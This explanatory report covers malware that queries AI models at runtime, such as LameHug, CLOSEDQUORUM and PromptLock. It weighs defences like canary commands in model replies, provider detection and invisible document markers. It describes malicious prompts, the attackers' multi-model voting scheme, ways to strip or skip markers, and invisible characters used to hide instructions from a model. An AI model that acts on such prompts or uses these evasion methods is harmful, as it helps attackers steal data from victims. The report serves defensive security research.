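Contact with an AI service also does not prove that malware is using a model. Wallarm describes SesameOp, a program discovered by Microsoft that uses OpenAI's API as a mailbox to collect encrypted commands from its operators. A search for keys might find such a program, but an intent classifier would have no readable prompt to judge. Akamai found malware whose traffic to its own control server only imitated the form of a request to a model. Akamai's researchers had expected another case of a model writing code for an attacker.

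### How many families call a model

By late 2026 researchers had described at least nine malware families that call a model while running. A family is a group of related samples that share code, so the count doesn't measure how many machines they infected.

| Family | Where it sends its requests | Seen in real attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | OpenAI | No evidence |
| PromptFlux | Google | No, still in development |
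| HonestCue | Google | Not reported, probably a trial version |
| PromptSpy | Google | Not established |
| PromptSteal (LameHug) | Hugging Face, which hosts open models | Yes, in Ukraine |
| QuietVault | AI tools on the victim's machine | Yes |
| NIK C2 | OpenAI | Yes |
| ClosedQuorum | Up to four providers | Not confirmed |
| PromptLock | A model run locally | No, a university prototype |

Three of the nine families have turned up in real operations. The table will be missing some, because researchers find much of this malware on VirusTotal, and an author who never uploads a sample there is harder to catch. The method depends heavily on careless authors. All the HonestCue samples, for example, came from a single uploader, who made small changes between them and was probably testing them against antivirus products.

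McBroom's survey of August 2026 covers 12 samples, from five families, that reached protected machines. McBroom does not describe any of the five families as calling a model while running, so the survey's seemingly lower figure may not be comparable. The largest group was FunkSec, ransomware probably written with a model's help. The most widespread sample, a conventional malicious program posing as a recipe finder, reached more than 50 organisations.

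However, the survey's records from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before its publication. Google identified PromptFlux and saw PromptSteal in use that same month, and HonestCue did not appear until September. The survey is good evidence that malware calling a model was very rare on company machines in the first half of 2025, but it cannot rule out an increase since then. McBroom's conclusion that AI changes how malware is written but not how it behaves also fits FunkSec much better than it fits a program that gets new commands from a model each time it runs.

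Attackers may be moving to other methods. In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly going beyond simple prompts and using groups of autonomous AI agents. SecurityWeek describes a group linked to China experimenting with AI development tools to automate break-ins and the steps that follow. An attacker can run such software on their own computers and send only the resulting commands to the victim's machine, which may then hold no key or prompt to find. If the attacker uses a commercial model, its provider would still receive the requests.

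### Questions that the records leave open

A provider that has the key, the prompt and the time of each request may still not know what the client is for. HonestCue's request could have come from somebody writing an ordinary updater. A canary output in the code that Gemini returned could show that a machine had run the code, but an honest developer testing it would trigger the canary too. To detect bad intent, the provider would have to include something in the reply that an honest user would leave alone, such as a password that appears to belong to somebody else.

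Providers also struggle to tell which accounts belong together. Google found one group linked to China using software that pools accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and another testing a script that registers paid accounts and immediately cancels them. Tools that combine many keys behind one address can hide each user's pattern of requests. Google recommends studying the network infrastructure behind these tools, which requires no deception. Providers can also link accounts that send identical prompts, but attackers can avoid this by varying the prompts.

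A marker in the model's output could link accounts even when the prompts differ. A program like PromptFlux must send its source code to the model to have it rewritten. If Gemini had given one variable in the new version a unique, meaningless name, a working copy would have sent that name back an hour later, and Google could have recognised it even if the request came with a different key. This would not work with HonestCue, which runs the code it receives and has no reason to send it back.

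Finally, a request from known malware does not prove there is a victim. Analysts run samples on isolated machines to see what they do, and McBroom found companies repeatedly submitting published samples to test their own defences. If the sample still has a working key, each of these runs can send the provider a genuine malware prompt.

A signal from the machine that runs the model's answer could help most when the request has passed through a reseller or a pool of shared accounts, because it could reveal the address of a machine that the provider had never seen. When malware contacts the provider directly, the provider already has the infected machine's network address. The signal then adds only that the machine acted on the answer, which an analyst's test machine might also do.

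## Planting a trap in the model's reply: LameHug and CLOSEDQUORUM

A provider could hide a signal in the commands a model returns, which malware would trigger by running them. Whether this works depends on how much of the model's answer the malware uses. LameHug ran everything the model sent back, whereas CLOSEDQUORUM accepts only choices from a fixed menu and follows the most common choice among up to four models. Nobody has publicly tested such a signal on either program, so predictions of how they would react rest only on analysts' descriptions of their code.

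### What LameHug did with an answer

In July 2025 Ukrainian government offices received emails that seemed to come from a ministry official. The attackers sent them from an email account they had broken into, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that protects government communications. The attachment was named like a PDF but was an archive containing a program. The agency's emergency response team, CERT-UA, named the program LameHug and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian intelligence. Google calls the same malware PromptSteal.

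Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, analyzed samples to see what they sent. One version showed the victim a decoy document while it ran in the background. Others were disguised as AI image generators and actually requested a picture of a naked woman while they searched the computer.

The version with the decoy document had two prompts, stored in Base64 so that a plain text search of the file would miss them. It used the first to request commands to create a folder called "info" and fill a text file there with details of the computer, its running programs, its network and its organisation's user directory. It used the second to request commands to copy Office, PDF and text files from the victim's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders into "info". Both prompts included an instruction to return only commands, on one line.

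The requests went to Hugging Face and specified Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The web address in the malware also included the name of Hyperbolic, a company that runs models for Hugging Face's customers, so Hugging Face and Hyperbolic probably both handled each request. Alibaba would not have seen the requests, because it had published the model for anyone to run.

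CERT-UA recorded one of the replies, a single line of 21 Windows commands. The first creates the folder, and the other 20 add information to the text file. The symbol "&&" joins them, so Windows runs each command only if the one before it succeeded. LameHug ran the line without checking it. Separate code that the attackers had written in advance then uploaded the results to a server or a hijacked website, depending on the version.

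So a provider could have changed what the attackers received by changing the model's answer, which determined what went into the folder. It couldn't have redirected the upload, because the attackers' own code set the destination.

Simonovich thinks APT28 was testing an idea, because the code is simple and makes little effort to hide its use of AI. But the targets were real, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says this was the first time it saw malware query a model in a live operation.

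### What the provider could have sent instead

Hugging Face could have cut LameHug off without a trap by cancelling the keys it used. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* counted 284 different Hugging Face keys across the LameHug samples, all from a collection of leaked credentials that had been circulating since 2023. If the malware used many of these keys, Hugging Face could also have spotted it, because many unrelated customers would suddenly have started sending the same two prompts.

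If the provider had recognised the prompts and wanted to do more than end the conversation, it could have replied with a refusal, a harmless command or a marker.

A refusal would have worked surprisingly well, because LameHug would have tried to run the model's apology as a Windows command, and Windows would have returned an error. The folder would never have filled up, so the attackers would have had little or nothing to upload. But they would have noticed the failure quickly, and the provider would have learned nothing beyond what was already in its logs.

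A harmless command would have hidden the failure for longer. The model could have replied with commands that create the folder and write an invented description of an ordinary office computer into it, so the attackers would have received the kind of file they expected. For the second prompt, it could have replied with a command to copy documents from a folder certain to be empty. These decoy capabilities would protect the victim but produce no signal.

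A marker could have produced a signal, and the provider could have used one in at least three ways.

The obvious trap is a command that visits a web address the provider has given to nobody else. With LameHug, the trap's position in the line of commands would have mattered. The last eight commands in the recorded reply use a tool called dsquery, which most office computers don't have. On a computer without it, the line would stop at the first of those eight, and a trap placed later would never run. A trap at the front would run, but if a firewall blocked the visit, Windows would skip the rest of the line, which would accidentally stop the theft too.

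A quieter way is to give the commands an unusual label that has no effect when they run. Many companies have security software that records the commands run on their machines, and they could search those records for labels that the provider had sent to suspected malware. The infected computer would not contact anyone new, but the provider and the victim's security team would need a way to share the labels. The method would not help a small organisation without such software.

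The third way is for the reply to add a line to the file that LameHug is about to send to the attackers, containing a unique web address or a fake password. Any later use of either would point towards whoever received the stolen files, whereas the first two markers can only identify the victim. HoneyRoute's design also includes bait credentials, for clients that a gateway already suspects. The trap seems unlikely to work against APT28. The attackers might search thousands of stolen files with a program and never read that line, and a group that sends its email from other people's accounts would probably also test a password from other people's computers.

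### The command runs on somebody else's computer

LameHug contacted Hugging Face directly from the infected machine, so a marker that sent a signal back to the defenders would only have confirmed that the commands ran, without revealing the attackers.

Attackers sometimes expose themselves without any trap. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an Iranian state group that gave Gemini one of its own scripts and asked for help with it. The script contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

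A command planted in a reply to LameHug would have run on a government office's computer in a country at war. The office was not the provider's customer and had not accepted its terms of service. Even a simple command can overwrite a file or fill a disk, and an unexpected one might alert the attackers, who could then destroy evidence. A customer who is wrongly given a bad answer can complain to the provider, but the owner of an infected machine may not know that the provider was involved.

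Mistakenly suspecting a legitimate user would cause a different problem. A system administrator might ask for much the same inventory that LameHug requested, and receive commands that also secretly contact a web address. If the administrator ran them on 500 office computers, the company's security team would see 500 machines contacting an address that nobody recognises, and reasonably conclude that they were infected.

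A call-home marker is therefore worth using in only a narrow range of cases. Before CERT-UA described LameHug, its prompts looked like ordinary administration, so a provider that planted markers in replies to such prompts would have sent nearly all of them to honest customers. Afterwards, the provider could match the exact prompts with very few errors, but it could also have cut the malware off. To justify answering the malware with a marker instead, it would need to expect something valuable, such as a lead on the attackers.

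A harmless label is easier to justify because it does nothing on the machine. A refusal is also easier to justify, since it gives the malware less to run.

### When the authorities sent commands to infected machines

Police have sent instructions to infected computers before, on a much larger scale. In each of the best-known cases, officials had first obtained legal authority or were acting within a criminal investigation.

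Retadup was a worm that spread mainly in Latin America. In 2019 researchers at the antivirus company Avast found a flaw in how it communicated with its control server, which let whoever ran the server send a reply that made the worm delete itself. Much of the server infrastructure was in France, so Avast took the idea to the French gendarmerie, which replaced the server after a prosecutor approved. Infected machines then connected as usual for instructions and received the reply that removed the worm.

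Someone who controls a malware server can often clean machines by sending them a removal script. Avast distinguished this from the Retadup method, which did not make victims run any extra code. The distinction also applies to AI providers, because a call-home command in a reply to LameHug would have been extra code.

The police operation against Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malware, came closer to a canary output. In January 2021 police in several countries seized Emotet's servers, and German federal police arranged for infected machines to download a replacement file. The file made the machines contact a police server instead of the criminals' servers, and removed Emotet three months later. German police said the redirection was meant to secure evidence and identify affected systems so that their owners could clean them. The US Justice Department,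 which also worked on the case, stressed that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the file, on servers outside the United States.

The spying program PlugX is the most useful comparison, because a private company controlled the channel and chose not to use it. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired an internet address that an abandoned version of PlugX still contacted, and infected computers around the world began connecting to Sekoia for instructions. Sekoia could have sent PlugX's built-in self-delete command, but it left the decision to national authorities because of the legal difficulties. French authorities began a clean-up in July 2024, and the FBI obtained the first of nine American warrants the following month.

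| Operation | What infected machines received | Authority | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retadup, 2019 | A reply that made the worm delete itself | Approval from a French prosecutor | More than 850,000 infections removed |
| Emotet, 2021 | A file that redirected them to police, then removed Emotet | A German criminal investigation, with partners abroad | About 1.6 million infected computers identified beforehand |
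| PlugX in the US, 2024–2025 | PlugX's own command to delete itself | Nine warrants from a federal court | About 4,258 computers cleaned |

The FBI tested the PlugX command beforehand and told the court that it would not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. The FBI could do this because the command was always the same and PlugX's developers had built it in. LameHug's analysts describe no such command. A provider wanting to remove LameHug would have had to write instructions for finding and deleting a program on machines the provider had never seen.

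In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime not only to break into a computer but also to knowingly send a command and thereby intentionally damage one without authorisation. It may therefore not be enough for an AI provider to argue that it never enters anyone's computer because the malware requests the reply and then runs it. A marker that only makes the machine visit a web page might not count as damage, but one that also collected information from the machine would invite a charge of unauthorised access. Computers infected with Retadup also requested their instructions, and the gendarmerie still waited for the prosecutor's approval.

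The provider's safest course is therefore to refuse or give answers that do less than the malware requested, and to involve the authorities before adding anything that acts on the victim's machine. The rules for companies may be changing. *Is Cyber missing the Marque?* (Baccio, 2026) discusses a White House memorandum from summer 2026 on private companies taking part in offensive cyber operations that the US government authorises. Such a scheme could give a provider a partner with legal powers, though US permission would not necessarily protect the provider in the country where the infected computer was.

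### CLOSEDQUORUM and its menu of four actions

In September 2026 Ryan Fetterman of Talos, Cisco's security research group, described CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that lets AI models choose its next step. It tries to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and can query DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. According to Fetterman, it needs no continuing orders from a person or from a server the attacker runs. Traces in the file connect its developer to posts about card fraud on criminal forums.

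Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant* reports that when the program starts, it collects the computer's name, the type and number of its processors, its Windows version, and whether the program has administrator rights. It puts these details into every prompt. The accompanying instruction to the model begins "You are an advanced malware strategist."

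The model must choose one of four actions, and it can supply settings to go with its choice:

- "steal" starts three functions that take passwords and other data.
- "inject" hides malicious code inside another program.
- "persist" makes the malware survive a restart.
- "move" does nothing in the sample that Talos analysed, because no code was attached to it. The name suggests spreading to other machines.

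This menu defeats most of the traps that might have worked on LameHug. A web address or shell command elsewhere in the answer would have no effect, because the program reads only the choice and its settings. A marker could go into one of the settings, but it would work only if the program used that setting after the vote.

### When one altered answer changes the vote

The program queries the models one at a time and picks the action with the most votes. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's choice breaks a tie. If every model fails to answer, the program gets a result that matches none of its actions, so it sleeps and tries again later.

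Suppose DeepSeek and Qwen choose "steal", while Mistral and Gemini choose "persist". The vote is tied, so DeepSeek's choice wins and the malware steals. Now suppose one or more providers recognise the request and return "move" instead, because "move" does nothing.

| Whose answer becomes "move" | Votes | What the malware does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | steal 2, persist 2 | Steals, on DeepSeek's deciding vote |
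| Gemini's | steal 2, persist 1, move 1 | Steals |
| DeepSeek's | steal 1, persist 2, move 1 | Makes itself survive a restart |
| Gemini's and Mistral's | steal 2, move 2 | Steals, on DeepSeek's deciding vote |
| Gemini's and DeepSeek's | steal 1, persist 1, move 2 | Nothing |

In this example, Google could not have changed the result on its own. DeepSeek could have, but only from one harmful action to another. The victim would have kept the passwords until the next vote, but the malware would have been harder to remove.

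DeepSeek acting alone can make the malware do nothing only if the other three models all choose different actions. If each picked at random from the three working actions, that would happen in 6 of the 27 possible combinations, or 22%. Real models given the same prompt will probably agree more often, which makes the chance smaller. No other provider acting alone can make the malware do nothing unless another model also happens to choose "move".

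Two providers working together could ensure that "move" won, as long as one of them was DeepSeek. Their two votes would either win outright or tie, and DeepSeek's choice would settle the tie. Without DeepSeek, all three other providers would have to take part to be sure of winning, which would require companies in the United States, France and China to agree on what to tell the malware. The developer could defeat the arrangement by changing the tie-break or by attaching some code to "move".

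Refusals are even less effective when only some providers refuse. If Google, Mistral and Qwen's provider all declined, DeepSeek's single vote would decide. Decipher quotes Fetterman as saying that using four providers makes a decision more likely when one model doesn't respond or its safety rules block the request. Fetterman also lists refusals, rate limits, badly formed answers and the predictable tie-break as weaknesses that defenders could exploit.

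### Four companies that could record the request

The vote protects the malware from a single altered answer, but it also sends the request to up to four companies, any of which can record it regardless of the vote's outcome. If all four had an independent 50% chance of noticing the request, the chance that at least one noticed would be about 94%. Their chances would not really be independent, since all four would receive much the same text, and wording that got past one classifier might get past the others.

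The version Talos found tells the model that it is a malware strategist. An ordinary classifier should easily flag such a request, so a provider would not need a canary to become suspicious. But a developer could easily replace that sentence, and the provider would then see only a program that repeatedly sends a computer's details and asks for one of four words.

If the providers compared records, they could see the same computer name appearing at several companies within a short time. Some legitimate software also sends one question to several models and compares the answers, so the pattern would not prove much by itself. The victim's security software is better placed to detect the malware because it can also see what the program does on the computer. Decipher quotes Talos researchers pointing out that few legitimate programs contact several AI services while also reading the part of Windows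 that holds login credentials.

In *When command and control moves into model APIs*, Neely (2026) cautions that nobody has established what each provider can see, or whether any of them has detected CLOSEDQUORUM. Neely also asks how providers could share warnings without exposing customers' data.

Providers may have had nothing to detect. The public sample contains "dummy_api_key" where each provider's key should be, and a dummy address for the Discord channel it would post to. No provider would accept such a key, so Talos never saw the whole process run. Talos worked out the voting rule by reading the code, and found development versions in which the author had inserted credentials when building the program. It has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a real target. Searching provider logs for the dummy key wouldn't help much, because honest programmers often use similar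 placeholders.

### How CAIRN finds such programs

Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN, the search toolkit it released on the same day. CAIRN works from information that others have already gathered about a suspicious file, such as its readable text, its antivirus labels and its behaviour in a test environment, and never downloads or runs the file itself. Fetterman says it uses up to 24 filters to pick out candidates. One looks for text written to mislead an AI system that might analyse the file, and another looks for the syntax of AI tool calls next to attack-related terms.

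The toolkit then sorts the files it finds into three tiers. Files in the lowest tier contain traces of AI, as plenty of harmless software does. Files in the middle tier contain a combination of traces that suggests what the AI is for, such as a provider's address and a known method of controlling malware. Files in the top tier match the fingerprint of a named malware family. Each higher tier includes fewer harmless files, much as requiring two tripwires reduces false alarms. CAIRN also draws a graph connecting files that share an uploader, web domain or AI provider, so one discovery can lead to others.

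TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that Fetterman expected a boom after LameHug, but found only about nine named families a year later. CAIRN has since found about 20 more examples, using a broad definition of AI-integrated malware which includes programs that attack AI systems or steal access to them.

If a provider searched its records for a prompt that Talos recovered, it could also find out whether the malware had ever made a successful request, which Talos can't tell from the file.

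### No provider has reported using one

As of early December 2026, no AI provider had publicly described planting a canary output in a reply to malware. A provider might have done so secretly. But Google has written at length about how it responds to malware that uses Gemini, and the measures it names do not include canary outputs.

The nearest recent experiment planted traps in prompts instead of replies. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes how Dragos, a security company, sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing its own fake secrets. Attackers later used some of those secrets, which Dragos traced to three providers. In some cases, Dragos had asked for its data not to be kept. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, has removed three of them.

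Dragos was a customer checking whether AI companies leaked its prompts, and its bait never ran on anybody's computer. The experiment shows that a sender can put different markers in millions of messages and work out where a leak was from a single use. It also gives some support to hiding bait in the file that LameHug uploaded, since at least some thieves try the secrets they find. However, the people who used Dragos's fake secrets may have been looking specifically for secrets, while APT28 was collecting government documents.

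## Marked documents that the provider recognises on upload

Malware may send a victim's document to a model to find out what it contains. A marker in the document can work as soon as it is uploaded, whereas a marker in the model's reply works only if the malware acts on the reply. In March 2026, Raz and colleagues at New York University proposed document identifiers that a filter at the AI provider would look for in each upload before a model reads it. The provider could learn from a match which organisation the text came from, which the key and the network address may not reveal.

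The trap can catch only malware that uploads documents. Neither LameHug nor CLOSEDQUORUM sends the model any of the victim's documents, so neither would have triggered it unless its operators later gave stolen files to a hosted model to sort. PromptLock, the New York University prototype, is the clearest example of malware that has a model read the victim's files.

### A secret number for each file

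For each file, the organisation feeds a secret key and the file's name into HMAC-SHA256, a standard function whose output nobody can predict without the key. It keeps the first 128 bits of the result as the file's token. It adds two bytes in front to record the token's length, which makes 18 bytes to hide in the text. The provider holds a list of valid tokens and looks up any token it finds in an upload.

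This list needs updating whenever the organisation marks new files. In the public-key version, the organisation instead signs a short file identifier with a private key. The provider stores only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The provider doesn't need an update for each new file, and someone who broke into its systems could not forge markers. However, the hidden data grows from 18 bytes to 70.

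Neither version ties the token to the document's wording, so somebody who finds a marked document can copy its token into any other text.

### Hiding the number in the text

Raz and colleagues use three encodings that change individual characters:

- **Altered spaces.** The software replaces ordinary spaces with four other kinds of space that look the same on screen. Each carries two bits, so 18 bytes need 72 spaces, or a document of about 75 words.
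- **Zero-width characters.** These are invisible characters that the software inserts between visible ones. They also carry two bits each, and the software spreads them evenly through the document.
- **Swapped letters.** The software replaces some Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. A swapped letter stands for 1 and an unswapped one for 0. About 35% to 40% of the characters in English prose are eligible, so this takes around 400 characters of text.

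The letter swap works badly in some languages, including Ukrainian, so LameHug's victims could not easily have used it. Before encoding, the software converts any look-alike Cyrillic letters already in the text to Latin ones. In a Ukrainian document, this would leave many words with a mix of Cyrillic and Latin letters, which would look normal but disrupt searches and spell-checking.

A fourth encoding hides the number in the choice of words, so it needs a newly written document. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, generates the text. At each step, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software treats the number as a fraction between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick one of these options.

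Suppose the fraction is 0.6 and the text so far is "The meeting is on". GPT-2 gives Monday a probability of 50%, Friday 30% and Tuesday 20%. Monday gets the range from 0 to 0.5, Friday from 0.5 to 0.8, and Tuesday the rest. Since 0.6 falls in Friday's range, the software writes "Friday". It then works out that 0.6 is a third of the way through that range, and uses 0.33 to choose the next word. The provider can recover the number by running GPT-2 over the finished text and checking which range each word came from. It must use exactly the same model and settings, and one changed word can make everything decoded after it wrong.

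An organisation can add the three character encodings to documents it already has. Raz and colleagues estimate that marking 10,000 files this way would take less than ten seconds. The organisation can also generate decoy documents that combine the word-choice encoding with zero-width characters and swapped letters. Generating 10,000 of these would take 4 to 11 hours on a graphics card.

### How the provider checks an upload

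The filter tries each decoder in turn. It looks for the special characters, reconstructs a possible token and checks it against the list or the public key, then removes those characters before the next decoder runs. One valid token from any layer counts as a detection, and the filter can then block the request or send an alert.

Checking for the character encodings takes less than a millisecond. Checking the word choices as well takes about 0.19 seconds with the shorter token and 0.51 seconds with a signature. Raz and colleagues suggest stopping at the first match, which they say would bring the average delay back below a millisecond. But almost no upload contains a marker, so the filter would rarely find a match and stop early, and the provider would have to run GPT-2 on nearly everything it receives. At a hypothetical billion requests a day and 0.19 seconds each, this would occupy about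 2,200 graphics cards around the clock, before any savings from processing requests in batches.

### Which markers survive

Raz and colleagues put 100 documents of each kind through four increasingly harsh treatments. Ordinary handling included copying and pasting, re-wrapping lines and trimming stray spaces. Sanitising applied the routine clean-up that many services perform on text, such as converting unusual characters to standard forms. Targeted stripping removed every character outside the basic English set, as an attacker who suspected a marker might do. In the last treatment, a language model paraphrased the text.

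| Treatment | Marked real documents | Generated decoys | Decoys with altered spaces added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Sanitising | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Targeted stripping | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to the abstract, all methods achieve full recovery after sanitising. In the detailed results, however, recovery fell to 0% when either altered spaces or zero-width characters were used alone. The marked real documents reached 100% only because the swapped letters survived.

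Adding altered spaces made the decoys much weaker. Targeted stripping deleted those spaces instead of restoring ordinary ones, so words ran together and GPT-2 could no longer interpret the text. Sanitising first restored the ordinary spaces, and recovery was 96%, but an attacker could avoid that by stripping the text straight away.

The public-key version may be less robust than the table suggests. Raz and colleagues report that its results were equivalent, but in their speed tests the word-choice encoding alone worked for only 82% of unaltered documents with a signature, compared with 99% for the shorter token. They attribute this to a quirk of GPT-2's vocabulary that causes more failures in longer texts. Since only the word choices survive targeted stripping, the public-key version's success rate after such stripping would probably be well below 97%.

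Tests on real software give mixed results for invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) tested 130 of them. All 130 survived posting on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out. But at most 20 survived in a PDF, and copying the text from Firefox's PDF viewer removed all of them. An organisation that keeps its documents as PDFs could therefore lose many of these characters before an attacker gets to the files.

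Providers also have a reason to remove invisible characters, because attackers can use them to hide instructions to a model, as in the *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) experiments. A provider that does this would have to look for markers first.

None of the treatments cut the document. Zero-width characters run through the whole text, so any excerpt would lose some of them and therefore the token. Altered spaces and swapped letters start at the beginning, so they might survive if someone uploaded only the first page, but not only the last.

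### Rewriting the file, or leaving it out

An attacker can defeat every layer by paraphrasing each document with a local model before uploading it. Raz and colleagues accept this but argue that paraphrasing takes time, may garble the passwords and settings the attacker wants, and could alert security software if the model runs on the victim's machine.

The second drawback seems the most serious. 5,000 files would take only about eight minutes at the 100 milliseconds per file that the researchers suggest, though a careful rewrite would probably take much longer. An attacker who has already copied the files elsewhere can rewrite them without risking detection on the victim's machine. But a local model good enough to rewrite a document without losing the passwords might also be good enough to find them, leaving the attacker little reason to upload anything.

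Other researchers have developed text watermarks that tolerate more rewriting, but these are less precise or carry less information. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detected 96.5% of marked texts after synonyms had replaced 10% of the words. The method also wrongly flagged 2% of unmarked texts, which would mean 200,000 false alarms in 10 million uploads. *AliMark* (2026) presents a watermark designed to resist paraphrasing, but it shows only that a text is marked, not who owns it. According to *SAMark* (2026), a watermark becomes weak and hard to detect if the text is divided too finely in order to carry a longer message. Every bit of the New York University token has to be right, which avoids accidental matches but also means the token doesn't survive partial damage.

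Attackers can avoid the trap more simply by skipping marked files. A program can find Cyrillic letters in the middle of English words without knowing any key, and the researchers' own decoders check for such characters in under a millisecond. Raz and colleagues argue that attackers would have to clean every stolen file because marked ones look the same as the rest, but they look the same only to a person. The generated decoys can be detected in the same way, because they carry zero-width characters and swapped letters as well as the word-choice encoding. An organisation that expects careful attackers might do better to use the word-choice encoding alone.

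If the organisation marked most of its real documents, an attacker who skipped the marked ones would have little left to read, but employees would also set off the alarm far more often.

### The test against PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal. ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, though the company had not seen it in actual attacks. Two days later, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned that it came from NYU.

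*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains prompts instead of ready-made attack code. The program has a model write short scripts that examine the computer, list its files and read those most likely to be sensitive. The model then chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that mentions the victim's files. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), which would have cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices.

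The researchers ran open-weight models on their own hardware, partly because commercial providers would have blocked the requests and cancelled the keys. Even without marked documents, those providers therefore already had some protection against this program.

For the 2026 test, Raz and colleagues set up a virtual machine with 288 files. Ten looked sensitive, with names like "Crypto_Wallet_Seed_Phrase.txt", and two of those were candidates for marking. The researchers passed the ransomware's requests through a filter in front of a local model. Without the filter's protection, the ransomware finished its attack in 177 seconds. The filter detected it after 63 seconds with marked real documents and after 113 seconds with generated decoys. The difference came from how many times the model had to retry its scripts. The ransomware encrypted nothing in either protected run.

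The tempting file names were essential, because ransomware that picked ten of the 288 files at random would have had only about a 7% chance of including at least one of two marked files. In the 2025 experiments, Raz and colleagues found that the smaller of their two models identified 72% of sensitive files on a company server and 38% on an industrial controller. If those rates applied independently to two marked files, the model would choose at least one about 92% of the time on the server and 62% on the controller.

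The attack stopped because the filter rejected every request after it matched the marked file, so the ransomware could not get instructions for encrypting anything. Blocking only the marked upload might have achieved much less. In one of the 2025 runs, the larger model refused to extract the contents of the sensitive files, but the ransomware already had a list of targets and went on to encrypt them. Malware with spare API keys might also be able to continue after a lockout.

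This was a laboratory test with one run for each kind of marked document, and no commercial provider took part. The ransomware did not try to remove the markers. To find the generated decoy within the prompt, the filter looked for known delimiters, the symbols that mark where the document begins and ends. A provider would not know in advance which delimiters an unfamiliar program uses.

### An accidental match is almost impossible, but false alarms are not

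Raz and colleagues imagine 1,000 organisations that each mark 10,000 files, giving a list of 10 million tokens. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible tokens. The chance that a random candidate matches any token on the list is therefore

10⁷ × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻³².

If a provider checked a trillion random candidates a day for a century, the chance of even one accidental match would be about 1 in 10¹⁵. The researchers also ran their four decoders on 100 unmarked documents under both versions of the scheme, and none of the 800 attempts produced a valid match. This test is much weaker evidence than the calculation, because even a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no matches in 800 attempts about 45% of the time.

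However, it gives only the chance of mistaking an unmarked document for a marked one. The rate that matters for catching malware is how often legitimate users set off the alarm, and an employee does so every time they upload a marked file.

Employees often upload sensitive material to AI models. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler counted more than 410 million violations of its customers' data rules involving ChatGPT in 2025, up 99% from the year before. Most of the employees meant no harm and were trying to work more efficiently.

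Suppose a company marks 1% of its documents, and each of its 10,000 employees uploads one internal document a month. Employees would set off about 1,200 alarms a year. If malware set off one more, less than 0.1% of the alarms would be caused by malware, even though the filter had identified every marker correctly.

Raz and colleagues want the scheme to catch careless and malicious employees as well as malware. Alarms set off by employees would be useful to a company that forbids staff from uploading the marked documents. But a provider that mistook an employee's upload for the work of malware, and rejected all later requests, could cut off everyone who shared the employee's account.

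Nobody needs generated decoys for work, so they should cause fewer false alarms than marked real documents, but software could still upload one without anyone opening it. Zscaler's report, which Palmer quotes, warns about AI features built into collaboration software because they have access to the same sensitive content as employees.

Markers can also spread outside the organisation. Websites preserve invisible characters, so if somebody published a marked passage, readers could set off the alarm by pasting it into a chatbot. With the token list, the organisation could withdraw the leaked token. The public-key version would need a separate list of cancelled identifiers, which would bring back some of the upkeep it was meant to avoid.

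### Who would have to agree

The scheme depends on AI providers running the filter, and an attacker can choose a provider that doesn't. Raz and colleagues assume that providers will cooperate, but they also offer an alternative in which an organisation sends its own AI traffic through a filter it controls. This could catch malware inside the organisation's network if the organisation can decrypt the traffic, but it would miss a thief who had copied the files and uploaded them from somewhere else.

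This method would also miss an attacker who uses a local model. The researchers consider this an acceptable limit because most attackers and companies use hosted models, and they leave local ones to security software on the victim's machine. They cite their own ransomware as a program that calls an external service to avoid putting a large model on the victim's computer. But an external service doesn't have to belong to a commercial provider. In their 2025 experiments it was a second computer in the laboratory, and a criminal could rent a computer for the same purpose.

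Providers and organisations would also need a way to exchange keys. Raz and colleagues call this important but leave it out of their study, along with how a provider would notify an organisation. Somebody would also have to check who was registering markers, because otherwise a company could put a registered marker in its public documents and have providers block people who wanted a model's help in criticising those documents.

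A related use of invisible characters needs no cooperation from the provider. Li and colleagues mark documents so that their owner can later question a model to find out whether somebody trained it on them. In their tests, the method detected 96.7% of cases with no false positives. It could help against someone who collects documents as training data, but not against malware that uploads a file for a quick summary, because that would leave nothing in the model for the owner to find.

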